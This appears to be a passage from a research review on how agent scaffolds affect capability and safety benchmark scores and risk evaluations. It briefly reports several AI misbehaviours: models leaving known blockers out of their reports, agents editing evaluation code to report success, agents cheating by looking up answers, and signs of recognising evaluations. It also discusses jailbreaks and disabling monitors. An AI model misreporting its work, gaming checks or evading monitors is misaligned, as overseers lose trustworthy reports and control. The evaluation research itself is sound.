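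They also added parts of a product scaffold to mini-swe-agent one at a time, using the two strongest models on ProgramBench. File tools added 4.6 points for Qwen and 3.5 for DeepSeek, and subagents designed for the task added 5.9 and 4.5. A to-do list, the part closest to an imposed plan, gave only small gains. Compressing the context lowered their scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points. Most of the strong models' gains on this benchmark therefore came from tools and delegation rather than planning.

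Structure that relies on the model's own judgment can also favour strong models simply because they judge better. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), a second copy of the model reviewed each step and could replace it. Compared with a scaffold made of ordinary code, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 1 point and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 4, but lowered the score of the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 1 and that of Qwen3.6-35B, the weakest model, by 12. The Qwen reviewer replaced two-thirds of the steps it saw, and its edits did more harm than good. Self-review can still help a weak model, as Haiku's success with a rater on GAIA shows. That rater could only send the answer back with a reason, whereas the Qwen reviewer overwrote the work.

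### AgentSynth

The results in *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) are often closer to the expected pattern. *AgentSynth* builds desktop tasks by chaining up to six simple subtasks, giving six levels of difficulty, and tests 50 tasks at each level. In the bare condition, the model received the task, a screenshot and its earlier thoughts, and returned the next mouse or keyboard action. The comparison scaffold, Agent S3, adds explicit planning and checks of intermediate steps.

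Agent S3 roughly doubled the Level 1 success rates of the two weaker models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, and raised their success rates at the other levels. GPT-4.1 completed no tasks beyond Level 3 on its own, but with Agent S3 it completed 36% at Level 1 and 10% at Level 6. GPT-5.1 with Agent S3 completed 62% at Level 1 and 14% at Level 6.

These results support the claim that structure helps weak models, but not the claim that the benefit shrinks as models improve. Xie and colleagues report that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 reached the highest scores with the scaffold, but a high score does not show how much the scaffold contributed. Inside Agent S3, the advantage of GPT-5.1 over GPT-4.1 narrowed from 26 points to 4 as the tasks got harder, but this probably reflects a floor effect more than any levelling by the scaffold.

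Very low scores are also sensitive to grading errors. A language model judged whether each run had succeeded, and in a stress test it accepted 12% of near misses, such as a file saved under an almost correct name. If Agent S3 turns clear failures into near misses, part of its 10% score at Level 6 may come from runs that the judge wrongly accepted.

### Floors, ceilings and the choice of scale

In the same data, a scaffold's benefit can grow or shrink as models get larger, depending on which scaffold it is compared with. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested five scaffolds on small models that run on a home computer. Their own scaffold, Mingbird, scored highest with every model. Across three Qwen models with 0.75, 1.9 and 4.7 billion parameters, its lead over a minimal scaffold called pi shrank from 48 points to 18 and then 8. Its lead over mini-swe-agent fell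 from 65 points to 56, then rose to 82.

Neither sequence shows how models use structure. Mini-swe-agent requires replies in a format that none of these small models produces reliably, so its scores stayed between 1 and 15 out of 100, and Mingbird's lead over it mostly follows Mingbird's own score. Pi's score rose from 17 to 89, while Mingbird reached 97 and had almost no room left to improve. A fourth model, from a different family, adds an apparent peak in the middle. Wang and Huang conclude that their results cannot settle whether the effect grows or shrinks with model size.

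A ceiling effect also interfered with one prediction in the GAIA study. Starace expected planner-then-executor to help most on questions that included a document to read. At Level 2, Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all of those questions correctly with ReAct, so planning could not raise their scores.

Researchers sometimes try to remove floor and ceiling effects by replacing percentages with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Near 0% or 100%, a small change in percentage points can be a large proportional change in odds. In the ten-step illustration, the check multiplies the odds by 2.0 for the model at 99% per step, by 2.5 for the model at 90% and by more than nine for the model at 50%. The weakest model therefore gains most when measured in odds, although the middle model gains the most percentage points.

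The choice of scale can also reverse a real comparison. At Level 2 of GAIA, moving from ReAct to planner-then-executor added 19 points for Sonnet, the weaker model, and 17 for Gemini. But Gemini gained more when measured by the odds of success, which rose by a factor of 2.7, compared with 2.2 for Sonnet.

Both scales are valid. Percentage points show how many more tasks the agent will finish, which is usually what matters for risk. Odds are better for comparing how well a scaffold suits two models whose initial success rates are far apart. Statistical models of pass/fail results, including the one in the GAIA study, normally use the logarithm of the odds. A claim that the interaction is positive or negative therefore means little unless the scale is stated.

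Regression to the mean biases results towards the claim that structure helps less as models improve. Suppose two models would each complete half of all tasks in the long run. On 50 tasks, one could easily score 44% and the other 56% by chance. If both then run in a scaffold that changes nothing, each has an expected score of 50%. On average, the "weak" model will appear to gain 6 points and the "strong" one to lose 6, as the claim predicts.

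### Scaffolds that suit one strong model and not another

Structure doesn't constrain all strong models. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that switching from OpenHands to pi, a leaner scaffold, had opposite effects on two strong models. On 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 57.1% to 30.2%, while GPT-6 Astra's rose from 49.2% to 60.3%.

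The run records suggest that much of the variation came from scaffold rules that have little to do with planning, meaning how the scaffold divides or orders a task. Pi sets no default time limit on shell commands, and 34 runs on two of the benchmarks hung on their final command. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on most of its commands. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action, and this rule ended 48 runs in which the model Kimi K3 kept leaving out a required argument.

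Similar mismatches may explain why studies disagree on whether strong models are more sensitive to the choice of scaffold. *Harness-Bench* (2026) found that models with higher average scores varied less across seven scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), the open model GLM-5.1 stayed within one point across all four scaffolds, while Claude Opus 4.8 ranged from 92.3% in Anthropic's Claude Code to 69.8% in Codex, which OpenAI built for its own models.

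The scoring rule also affects how much scaffolds appear to matter. In *Harness-Bench*, the top model's average score varied little across scaffolds, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, but the share of tasks on which it earned full credit varied by 9 points. An agent that misses one small requirement can still earn most of the partial credit, so a near-maximum average can hide differences that matter to anyone who needs the finished work.

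A scaffold made by the model's own developer does not reliably outperform a general-purpose one either. In February 2026, METR reported a comparison of Claude Code and Codex with its own general-purpose scaffolds. It measured each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes 50% of the time. It estimated the uncertainty by recalculating the result on many random resamples of the data.

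Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. Codex gave GPT-5 a longer horizon than Triframe, one of METR's scaffolds, in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant, but in the second comparison the more structured scaffold, Triframe, did better. Triframe consults an advisor before every action, generates several candidate actions and has several raters choose among them, whereas Codex is a simple loop with detailed prompts.

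Preliminary measurements also suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe. On GAIA, the Claude models gained from Planner-Actor-Rater, which Starace loosely modelled on Triframe, while GPT-5.5 barely changed. The model versions, tasks and tools all differ, but the contrast makes it doubtful that benefiting from structure is a stable trait of a model family.

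METR's result does not prove that the scaffolds are equivalent. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply, and small changes to the prompts might have improved both products. A shortage of tokens seems unlikely to explain the result, since quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

### Two estimates of how much the scaffold matters

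Another approach is to measure how much of the variation in scores comes from models and how much from scaffolds, but two analyses that did this reached opposite conclusions.

The first uses the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of agent tests. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. Most benchmarks have their own specialist scaffold, and some also have a generalist one. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard's data on 18 models. They first predicted accuracy, on the log-odds scale, from the benchmark and the cost of the run, which explained about 52% of the variation. Then they added either a term for each model or a term for each scaffold. The scaffold terms explained more of the remaining variation than the model terms did.

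The second analysis, Exgentic by Bandel and colleagues, compared five agent designs and five models on six benchmarks. According to Rodionov, the choice among closed models explained more of the variation in performance than the choice of design, although design still mattered for any given model.

The two studies measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues measure performance at a fixed cost per run. Stronger models usually cost more, so fixing the cost removes some of the difference between models before the models' share is calculated. On one benchmark, a specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

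The scaffolds that Kapoor and colleagues compared also differ more from one another than Exgentic's do. A specialist scaffold can include tools and advice for its benchmark, whereas Exgentic used general designs and did not adapt how they solve tasks to each benchmark. Knowledge of the benchmark can also invalidate the comparison. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard one specialist scaffold for customer-service tasks because of leaked data.

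The calculation itself may favour scaffolds. Most specialist scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so their terms can fit that benchmark closely. But each model has one term for all benchmarks. If a model is good at programming but poor at web browsing, its term fits neither well.

Finally, any such share depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers included. For example, if two models differ by 10 points on average and two scaffolds also differ by 10, each choice accounts for the same amount of variation. If the researchers replace the weaker model with one that scores 40 points lower, the gap between the models grows to 50 points while the gap between the scaffolds stays at 10. The models then account for 25 times as much variation as the scaffolds, because variance grows with the square of the difference.

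Neither share shows whether scaffolds help weak models more than strong ones. A scaffold that added 20 points to every model would explain a lot of the variation in scores, even with no interaction between scaffold and model. Gundlach and colleagues' comparisons of individual models are more relevant. On ScienceAgentBench, a scaffold that lets the agent debug its own code made models consistently more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, switching from the generalist scaffold to a specialist research scaffold improved some models and made others worse.

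### The claim as a general law

The claim that structure helps weak models and constrains strong ones is false as a general law. Stronger models often benefit less on tasks they already do well, but much of that is because their high scores leave little room to improve. The software-repair results are the best evidence of a real decline, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro had ample room to improve and OpenCode still added almost nothing. On harder tasks, stronger models can benefit more than weaker ones, as they did on ProgramBench and probably at Level 2 of GAIA.

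There is much less evidence that structure harms strong models. With the faulty runs excluded, no model stronger than Haiku scored clearly worse on GAIA with a plan than in ReAct. A model's strength alone is therefore not a reason to expect harm, though a bad plan or a restrictive safety scaffold could still cause it. A bad scaffold can hurt even a strong model, as Opus 5's 27-point drop in pi illustrates.

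Evaluators can't assume that the elicitation gap will close as models improve. They tend to replace a benchmark once models approach its maximum score, and the strongest models then score in the middle of the range again on the harder replacement, where a better scaffold can add the most.

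## How a scaffold changes measured safety

Estimates of risk depend on both what an agent can do and how it tends to behave. A scaffold can change behaviour without changing capability, as when Soteria's plan led Claude Opus 4.6 to hand fewer retail customers over to a human. Developers often measure tendencies such as bias by asking a model benchmark questions without a scaffold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether those scores hold when the model runs inside a scaffold.

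### Four benchmarks in four configurations

The study covers six models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 2, Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model answered questions from four benchmarks:

- BBQ tests for social bias. Some passages don't contain the answer, and the safe choice is then "unknown".
- TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.
- The sycophancy questions come from users who describe themselves and their views. The safe answer resists the pressure to agree.
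- XSTest and OR-Bench, combined into one test, contain 125 harmful prompts that the model should refuse and 375 harmless ones that it should answer.

The first three are multiple-choice, and a language model judges the answers to the fourth. In the baseline, the model answers in a single call. The ReAct scaffold adds a loop with a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second call to the same model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call, and combines the results.

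Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112. Most of the excluded responses were Gemini's sycophancy answers, which came from an older version of the model, so the sycophancy results cover only five models.

### What it means to stay within two points

An ordinary significance test can show that a scaffold changes a score, but a non-significant result doesn't show that the scaffold is harmless, because the study may have been too small to detect the harm. An equivalence test requires evidence that the scaffold is harmless. The researcher decides in advance the largest difference that would be negligible, and declares two conditions equivalent only if the whole plausible range of the difference lies within that margin. Gringras set the margin at 2 percentage points in either direction.

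Without a scaffold, 75.9% of answers were safe. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered this by 0.8 points, with 95% intervals of 0.2 to 1.2 and 0.2 to 1.5. Both declines are statistically significant, but both scaffolds pass the equivalence test, so the harm is probably real but negligible by the standard set in advance. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points, or one more unsafe answer in every 14. One of the models tested, Opus 4.6, had helped build the test software, but the decline is still 5.6 points without its results.

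These averages hide larger changes. Only four of the 12 scaffold-benchmark pairs pass the equivalence test individually. The multi-agent scaffold raised the average TruthfulQA score by 4.1 points but lowered GPT-5.2's BBQ score by 11.9.

A higher score does not always mean safer behaviour either. Map-reduce raised the combined XSTest and OR-Bench score by 8.4 points, partly because GPT-5.2 refused fewer harmless prompts. But the share of harmful prompts that Llama 4 refused fell from 94.4% to 83.2%. Harmless prompts outnumber harmful ones three to one in this test, so a model that answered everything would score 75%, slightly above the 74.5% that the six models averaged without a scaffold.

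### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Most of the drop in scores under map-reduce came from TruthfulQA, where the average fell from 83.5% to 64.2%, and BBQ, where it fell by about 8 points. An invented BBQ-style question shows how this can happen. A passage mentions an older and a younger job applicant, and the question is which of them struggles with computers. The options are the older applicant, the younger applicant and "cannot be determined", which is correct because the passage has no information about their computer skills.

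First, the model receives the whole question and splits it into sub-questions, such as "What does the passage reveal about the applicants?" and "Which applicant struggles with computers?" Separate worker calls then answer these. Each worker receives only its own sub-question, without the three options, so it isn't told that "cannot be determined" is an acceptable answer, and it may name the older applicant. Finally, another call receives the original question, the options and the workers' answers. It can still choose correctly, but the workers' answers may include one that is confident and wrong.

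Gringras traced the input to each call in 150 map-reduce runs, some on questions without answer options. Option labels appeared in the input to 75 of the 150 splitting calls but only 8 of the 423 worker calls. To measure the effect, he reran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, giving every worker the options and an instruction to consider them.

| Model | No scaffold | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
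|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.5% | 78.5% | 93.0% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.0% | 50.5% | 70.5% | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 84.5% | 67.0% | 78.0% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 73.0% | 79.0% | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.0% | 71.5% | 71.5% | 0% |

Across the five models combined, passing the answer options to the workers recovered about 60% of the lost answers. Much of the apparent decline in safety therefore arose because the scaffold discarded the options from a multiple-choice test. The estimate is rough, because the workers' prompts also gained an instruction, and the recovery for GPT-5.2 could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 67%.

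Two smaller comparisons also suggest that map-reduce lowers accuracy because of missing information rather than longer reasoning or extra calls. Asking five models to reason at length, with the question intact, changed their accuracy by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered it by 5.5 to 30 points on the same questions. In another test, DeepSeek answered 50 BBQ questions in a map-reduce scaffold from LangChain, a software library for building agents. This scaffold also gives workers the original question, and DeepSeek's score fell by 4 points, compared with 28 in the study's own version.

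### The same question in two formats

Gringras also gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The table includes two comparison sets that don't measure safety: factual questions about AI, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
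| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Scores on the safety benchmarks were about 5 to 20 points higher in open-ended form than in multiple-choice form. The format can also change which model looks safest. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 scored highest in multiple-choice form, with 57.1% to Opus's 42.1%, but Opus scored highest in open-ended form, with 75.0% to GPT-5.2's 60.0%.

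The difference reflects both the format and the scoring method, because code extracts the chosen option from a multiple-choice answer, while a language model grades an open-ended one. A grader that was lenient on every benchmark would have raised the MMLU score too, but this one had separate instructions for each benchmark and may have been lenient on some.

Half of these runs used a simpler scaffold that gave the full question to three workers and combined their answers. In multiple-choice form, the models got 772 of 1,100 answers right both with and without it. In open-ended form, they got 837 with it and 843 without. Consulting several workers evidently does little harm if they all receive the whole question.

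The size of the format effect is uncertain. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier account of the study, put the BBQ difference at 16.2 points instead of 4.8, because it reported a multiple-choice score of 83.0% rather than 94.3%. The open-ended score was the same in both accounts. Scoring can also create differences between scaffolds. A keyword search for refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings, because it misclassified scaffolded models' long explanations as partial compliance.

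### Instructions to look for bias

Safety scaffolds often include a reviewer, and what the reviewer is told to do can matter more than whether there is one. Gringras compared chains of four calls that differed only in how insistently they told the model to look for bias (on 300 BBQ questions) or misconceptions (on 300 TruthfulQA questions). The table gives the score without a chain and the change under the most insistent instructions.

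| Model | BBQ | Change | TruthfulQA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.3% | −2.3 | 98.3% | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | −4.0 | 92.7% | +4.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | −13.0 | 90.7% | +3.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0% | −4.3 | 69.0% | +18.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.3% | −12.3 | 79.7% | +12.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 88.7% | −22.0 | 83.7% | +6.3 |

With neutral instructions, the same four calls changed no model's BBQ score by more than 4 points, so the wording caused most of the drop. The insistent reviewer made the models too cautious. On questions that the passage did answer, the share of "unknown" responses rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. These responses count as errors on BBQ, but they are not evidence of greater prejudice.

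The BBQ results are evidence against the claim that structure helps weak models and constrains strong ones, because the model with the highest initial score lost the least and the model with the lowest lost the most. The weaker models did gain more on TruthfulQA, but Opus was already within two points of the maximum score.

### Sycophancy under map-reduce

One sycophancy result looks like strong support for the claim. Under map-reduce, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. If strength is measured by the score without a scaffold, the scaffold helped the weakest model and harmed the strongest, with an interaction of −35.6 points. The last two columns of the table are relevant to possible explanations.

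| Model | No scaffold | Map-reduce | Change | Gain from open-ended format | Questions with leaked views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 | +32.9 | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 | +2.9 | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 | +16.4 | 58.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 | +31.4 | 29.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 | +14.3 | 25.8% |

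The three models in the middle don't follow the pattern. GPT-5.2, the second strongest, improved slightly, and the weaker DeepSeek got worse.

Regression to the mean is too small to explain the two large changes. Each score is based on about 500 questions, so its standard error is roughly 2 points, while the models' initial scores span 38 points. Regression would therefore move the extreme scores toward the mean by less than a point on average. Results from the other scaffolds also show that the initial scores were not flukes. Opus scored 47.2% in ReAct and 50.2% in the multi-agent scaffold, and Llama 4 scored 10.8% and 15.6%.

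Losing the answer options doesn't explain Opus's decline either. Opus gained more from the open-ended format than any other model did, so workers without options should have made it less sycophantic. Llama 4's improvement is more consistent with a format effect, although the final call still included the options.

A better explanation is that when the model split the question, it sometimes included the user's politics, values or stated opinions in the sub-questions and sometimes left them out. Opus gave non-sycophantic answers to only 18.7% of questions when the sub-questions included these views, compared with 46.0% when they did not. The second figure is close to its score without a scaffold. For Llama 4, the figures were 12.4% and 35.8%. Llama 4 may therefore have improved because most of its workers did not receive the user's views.

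Questions on which the user's views leak may provoke more sycophancy anyway, so Gringras also compared each map-reduce answer with the same model's unscaffolded answer to that question. Across the five models, sycophancy rose by 6.2 points where views leaked and fell by 4.3 where they did not, which are smaller changes but in the same direction. He suggests that more sophisticated models may split questions more thoroughly and so carry over more of the user's views, but he did not measure sophistication. GPT-5.2 leaked about as rarely as Llama 4 despite its high initial score, which counts against a simple link between leakage and model strength.

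The interaction between Opus and Llama 4 is therefore real, but it seems to depend on what information reaches the workers. An average over the five models would not show it, because map-reduce changed their combined score by only 0.4 points.

### From questions to working agents

All four benchmarks consist of single questions, so the 2-point result is weak evidence about agents on long tasks. The ReAct scaffold used a tool in only about a quarter of its runs and otherwise made a single call. An agent that works for hours can delete files, skip a required check or misreport what it did, and none of the four benchmarks measures this. In Agent-C's customer-service tests, which did count rule-breaking, the monitor's effect on small models was far larger than 2 points. Gringras also did not test for deception or dangerous capabilities.

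Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that these two OpenAI models, released in November 2026, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". For example, an agent that can't find a file it needs might finish the job without it and never tell the user. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions added in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

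The instructions change what the agent tends to do without changing the model. A low rate of omissions in Codex is therefore evidence of what Codex users can expect, but not of what a company would see if it ran GPT-6.2 Astra in its own scaffold without similar instructions. The improvement also does not fit the simple explanation that structure helps weak models, because the instructions correct a habit that was more common in these models than in their predecessor. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, so its reports may be more candid in a test than in ordinary work.

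## When a capability evaluation understates or overstates risk

A capability test misjudges risk when the scaffold in the test gives a different result from the scaffold in use when the harm occurs. In the notation for scores, the error is

error = S(model, tested scaffold, tasks) − S(model, threat scaffold, tasks).

The evaluation understates the risk when the error is negative and overstates it when the error is positive. Testers can measure the first term, but for the second they have to decide who or what could cause the harm and how much of the scaffold that person or agent controls.

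### Who controls the scaffold

A developer controls everything around a model in its own product, so if the danger is an accident in that product, the threat scaffold is the product's scaffold, including its safety parts. The developer may also run the model internally with fewer restrictions, or relax the product's restrictions in a later release. A score measured with the product's current scaffold doesn't cover either case.

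A customer who uses a model through a programming interface can add a planner, tools and retries to it. The customer can't remove a monitor that runs on the developer's servers, unlike one installed on the customer's own machine. But server-side safeguards can still fail. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) against the best-defended systems.

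Someone who has the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can discard the scaffold and train the model further. Safeguards inside the model are harder to remove, but they do not always last. AISI found that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models worked, but that further training might undo it. In AISI's cyber tests, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A safety scaffold around a closed model may therefore block an ability that anyone can soon get by downloading an open model without a scaffold. AISI cautions that this lag does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in cyber capability.

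An agent may be able to change its own scaffold if it can reach the files or credentials that control the scaffold. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), cites agents that edited the evaluation code so that it reported success. An agent with such access might also be able to edit a monitor.

A safety scaffold counts as protection only against those who cannot remove it.

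| Source of the threat | What it can change | Test that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Accident in the developer's product | Nothing | The product's scaffold, safety parts on |
| Customer using the interface | Can add planning, tools and retries | Best added scaffold, server-side safeguards on |
| Holder of the weights | Everything, including the model | Best scaffold after further training, all safeguards off |
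| The agent itself | Whatever it can reach | Best scaffold it could build, without the checks it could disable |

### No scaffold or a poor one

Testing a model with no scaffold, or a poor one, understates the risk from anyone who can build a better scaffold. There is no such error if the bare loop is already the best scaffold available.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, solved about 33% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified when given a command line, a Python shell, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%. A tester with only the first result would have put the model's success rate at little more than half of what people could already achieve with it.

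The higher figure is the best of many leaderboard entries, so it may be partly luck, but with 500 issues luck can explain only a few of the 29 points. Pimpale and colleagues note that top scaffolds often use more computation and build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing tests and retrying. Those prompts would help with most software repairs, so an attacker who needed code fixed could use them too.

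The researchers also forecast scores for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected 54% with simple scaffolds and 87% with the best ones. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they expected 55% and 66%. They attribute the smaller gap on Cybench to the fact that people had put much less effort into eliciting performance on it. A small elicitation gap is therefore weak evidence of safety if few people have looked for a better scaffold.

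Computing limits have a similar effect. AISI found that raising the cap on an agent's computation changed its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it could solve, and how fast the most advanced models appeared to improve.

### What the logs of failed runs contain

An agent may fail a task because the test is faulty, and reading the log can reveal the fault. Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of agent logs and collected examples from other evaluators. In some evaluations, tool-use errors accounted for more than half of failed tasks, and adding missing tools often improved performance by over 10%. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, overly strict grading led to a 17% underestimate for Opus 4.5. Graders also sometimes counted refusals as inability.

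Some tool-use failures reflect the model's own limits. If a model keeps calling a working tool with the wrong arguments, an attacker would face the same problem. But a failure caused by a broken or missing tool may hide capability, because an attacker can repair or install the tool.

Kirgis and colleagues also examined 13 agents on the 50 airline tasks of τ-Bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark used to test Soteria. They found flaws in 25 tasks: nine had expected answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing the flawed tasks raised the agents' average score, the share of tasks an agent completed in all five attempts, from 20.8% to 40.0%.

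Removing the flawed half of the tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%, but the number of completed tasks barely changed, from 10.4 of 50 to 10.0 of 25. The flawed tasks had therefore contributed almost nothing to the score. The researchers developed their criteria for flaws by looking at tasks that nearly every agent failed. This method is good at finding flaws that lower scores but would miss most flaws that raise them.

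### A different scaffold for each model

Giving each model the scaffold that suits it best is the right way to estimate what an attacker could do with that model. But if testers put more work into scaffolds for some models than for others, comparisons are misleading because the models that got less work look safer. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and less on the rest. METR treats the published horizons as reasonable lower bounds, but they may be closer to the actual horizons for the two models that got more tuning.

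Unequal effort in tuning scaffolds matters most when a developer argues that a new model is no more dangerous than one already in public use. In an invented example, the old model scores 60% in a carefully tuned scaffold and the new model scores 58% in a generic scaffold. The developer concludes that the new model adds no risk, although it could reach 70% with the same tuning. If the developer had tuned only the new model's scaffold, the comparison would exaggerate the added risk.

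### A safety scaffold left on during the test

Evaluating a model with a restrictive safety scaffold on understates the risk from anyone who can remove the scaffold. The five strongest models that Xu and colleagues tested completed 32.4% of tasks under CaMeL, compared with 86.4% without a defense. The lower figure applies to a customer whose requests must pass through CaMeL, and the higher one to a person who has downloaded the weights. In a test of dangerous tasks, a model that could carry out every attack would score zero if a monitor blocked them all.

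Testing a model with the whole safety scaffold off can also understate risk if an attacker would keep a part that improves performance, such as the Soteria planner that raised Claude Opus 4.6's retail score.

Testers can make the opposite mistake by removing safeguards that the person whose risk they are assessing could not remove. The resulting score is useful for judging the risk from stolen weights, but it overstates what an ordinary customer can do.

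### A scaffold that contains much of the solution

If the scaffold supplies the solution, the score overstates the model's own capability. Qian and colleagues, for example, studied scaffolds whose own code answered almost every question.

When a model scores high because of its scaffold, the two together are as dangerous as the score indicates if attackers can obtain the same scaffold. Restricting the model would then do little good, because attackers could use the scaffold with another model. The score overstates the risk if attackers lack the knowledge built into the scaffold or if the scaffold works only on the benchmark's tasks.

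An agent can also find the solution for itself in a way that would not work on a real target. Kirgis and colleagues cite cybersecurity agents that found the answers to published hacking challenges in online blogs. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Looking up an answer takes some skill, but it is weak evidence that the agent could break into a system with no published solution.

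### The same models at two thresholds

These are the scores from the ten-step illustration, where the structured scaffold combines a check and retry with a sometimes faulty plan.

| Model | Bare loop | Structured scaffold | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 35% | 51% | 51% |
| Strong | 90% | 86% | 90% |

Suppose a developer treats any model that scores above 50% as dangerous. The strong model exceeds this threshold in both scaffolds. The weak model scores 35% in the bare loop, so a developer who tests it only there will consider it safe, although an attacker who adds the structure can raise its score to 51%.

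If the threshold is 88%, the weak model scores below it in both scaffolds. The strong model scores 86% in the structured scaffold, so a developer who tests only there will consider it safe, even though an attacker can raise its score to 90% by removing the structure.

Any customer can add a plan from outside, so the weak model is a concern even if the developer never releases its weights. The strong model scores four points higher without the structure, but only for someone who can remove it. If the structure runs on the developer's servers and nobody can bypass it, 86% is the right figure for customers, and a bare test would wrongly put the model over the threshold.

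The margins are also too small to rely on. On 200 tasks, the standard error is about 3.5 points for a score of 51% and about 2 points for a score of 90%. Repeating the test could easily put either model on the other side of its threshold.

A score for single attempts can understate the risk further if an attacker can try again. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small company network. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 83% of the time. A defender who noticed the first attempt could lower those odds. Counting only complete successes also hides partial ability. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished the attack but completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps.

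Danger thresholds are often descriptions instead of percentages. OpenAI puts a model at its "Critical" cyber level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Testers still have to decide which scaffold, starting access and defences make a fair test of either ability.

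### The Zero Energy test

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes such a trial. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network that an agent must break into by itself. Earlier AISI ranges contained a planted attack route, but this one did not. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

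Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence about this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs only about 5% of the time. But the model attacked the same network in every run, so the results don't show what share of real companies it could break into.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and it states that the results do not reflect public use. This was the right condition for testing against OpenAI's threshold, which concerns what the model can do, and AISI thinks the results support the "Critical" rating. It is also the right condition for assessing the risk from a thief who has stolen the weights. The results overstate the risk from a member of the public by an unknown amount. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model with tighter safeguards and reserves a more permissive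 version for approved security users, whose use it still monitors. The risk from those users lies between the risk from the public and the risk from a thief.

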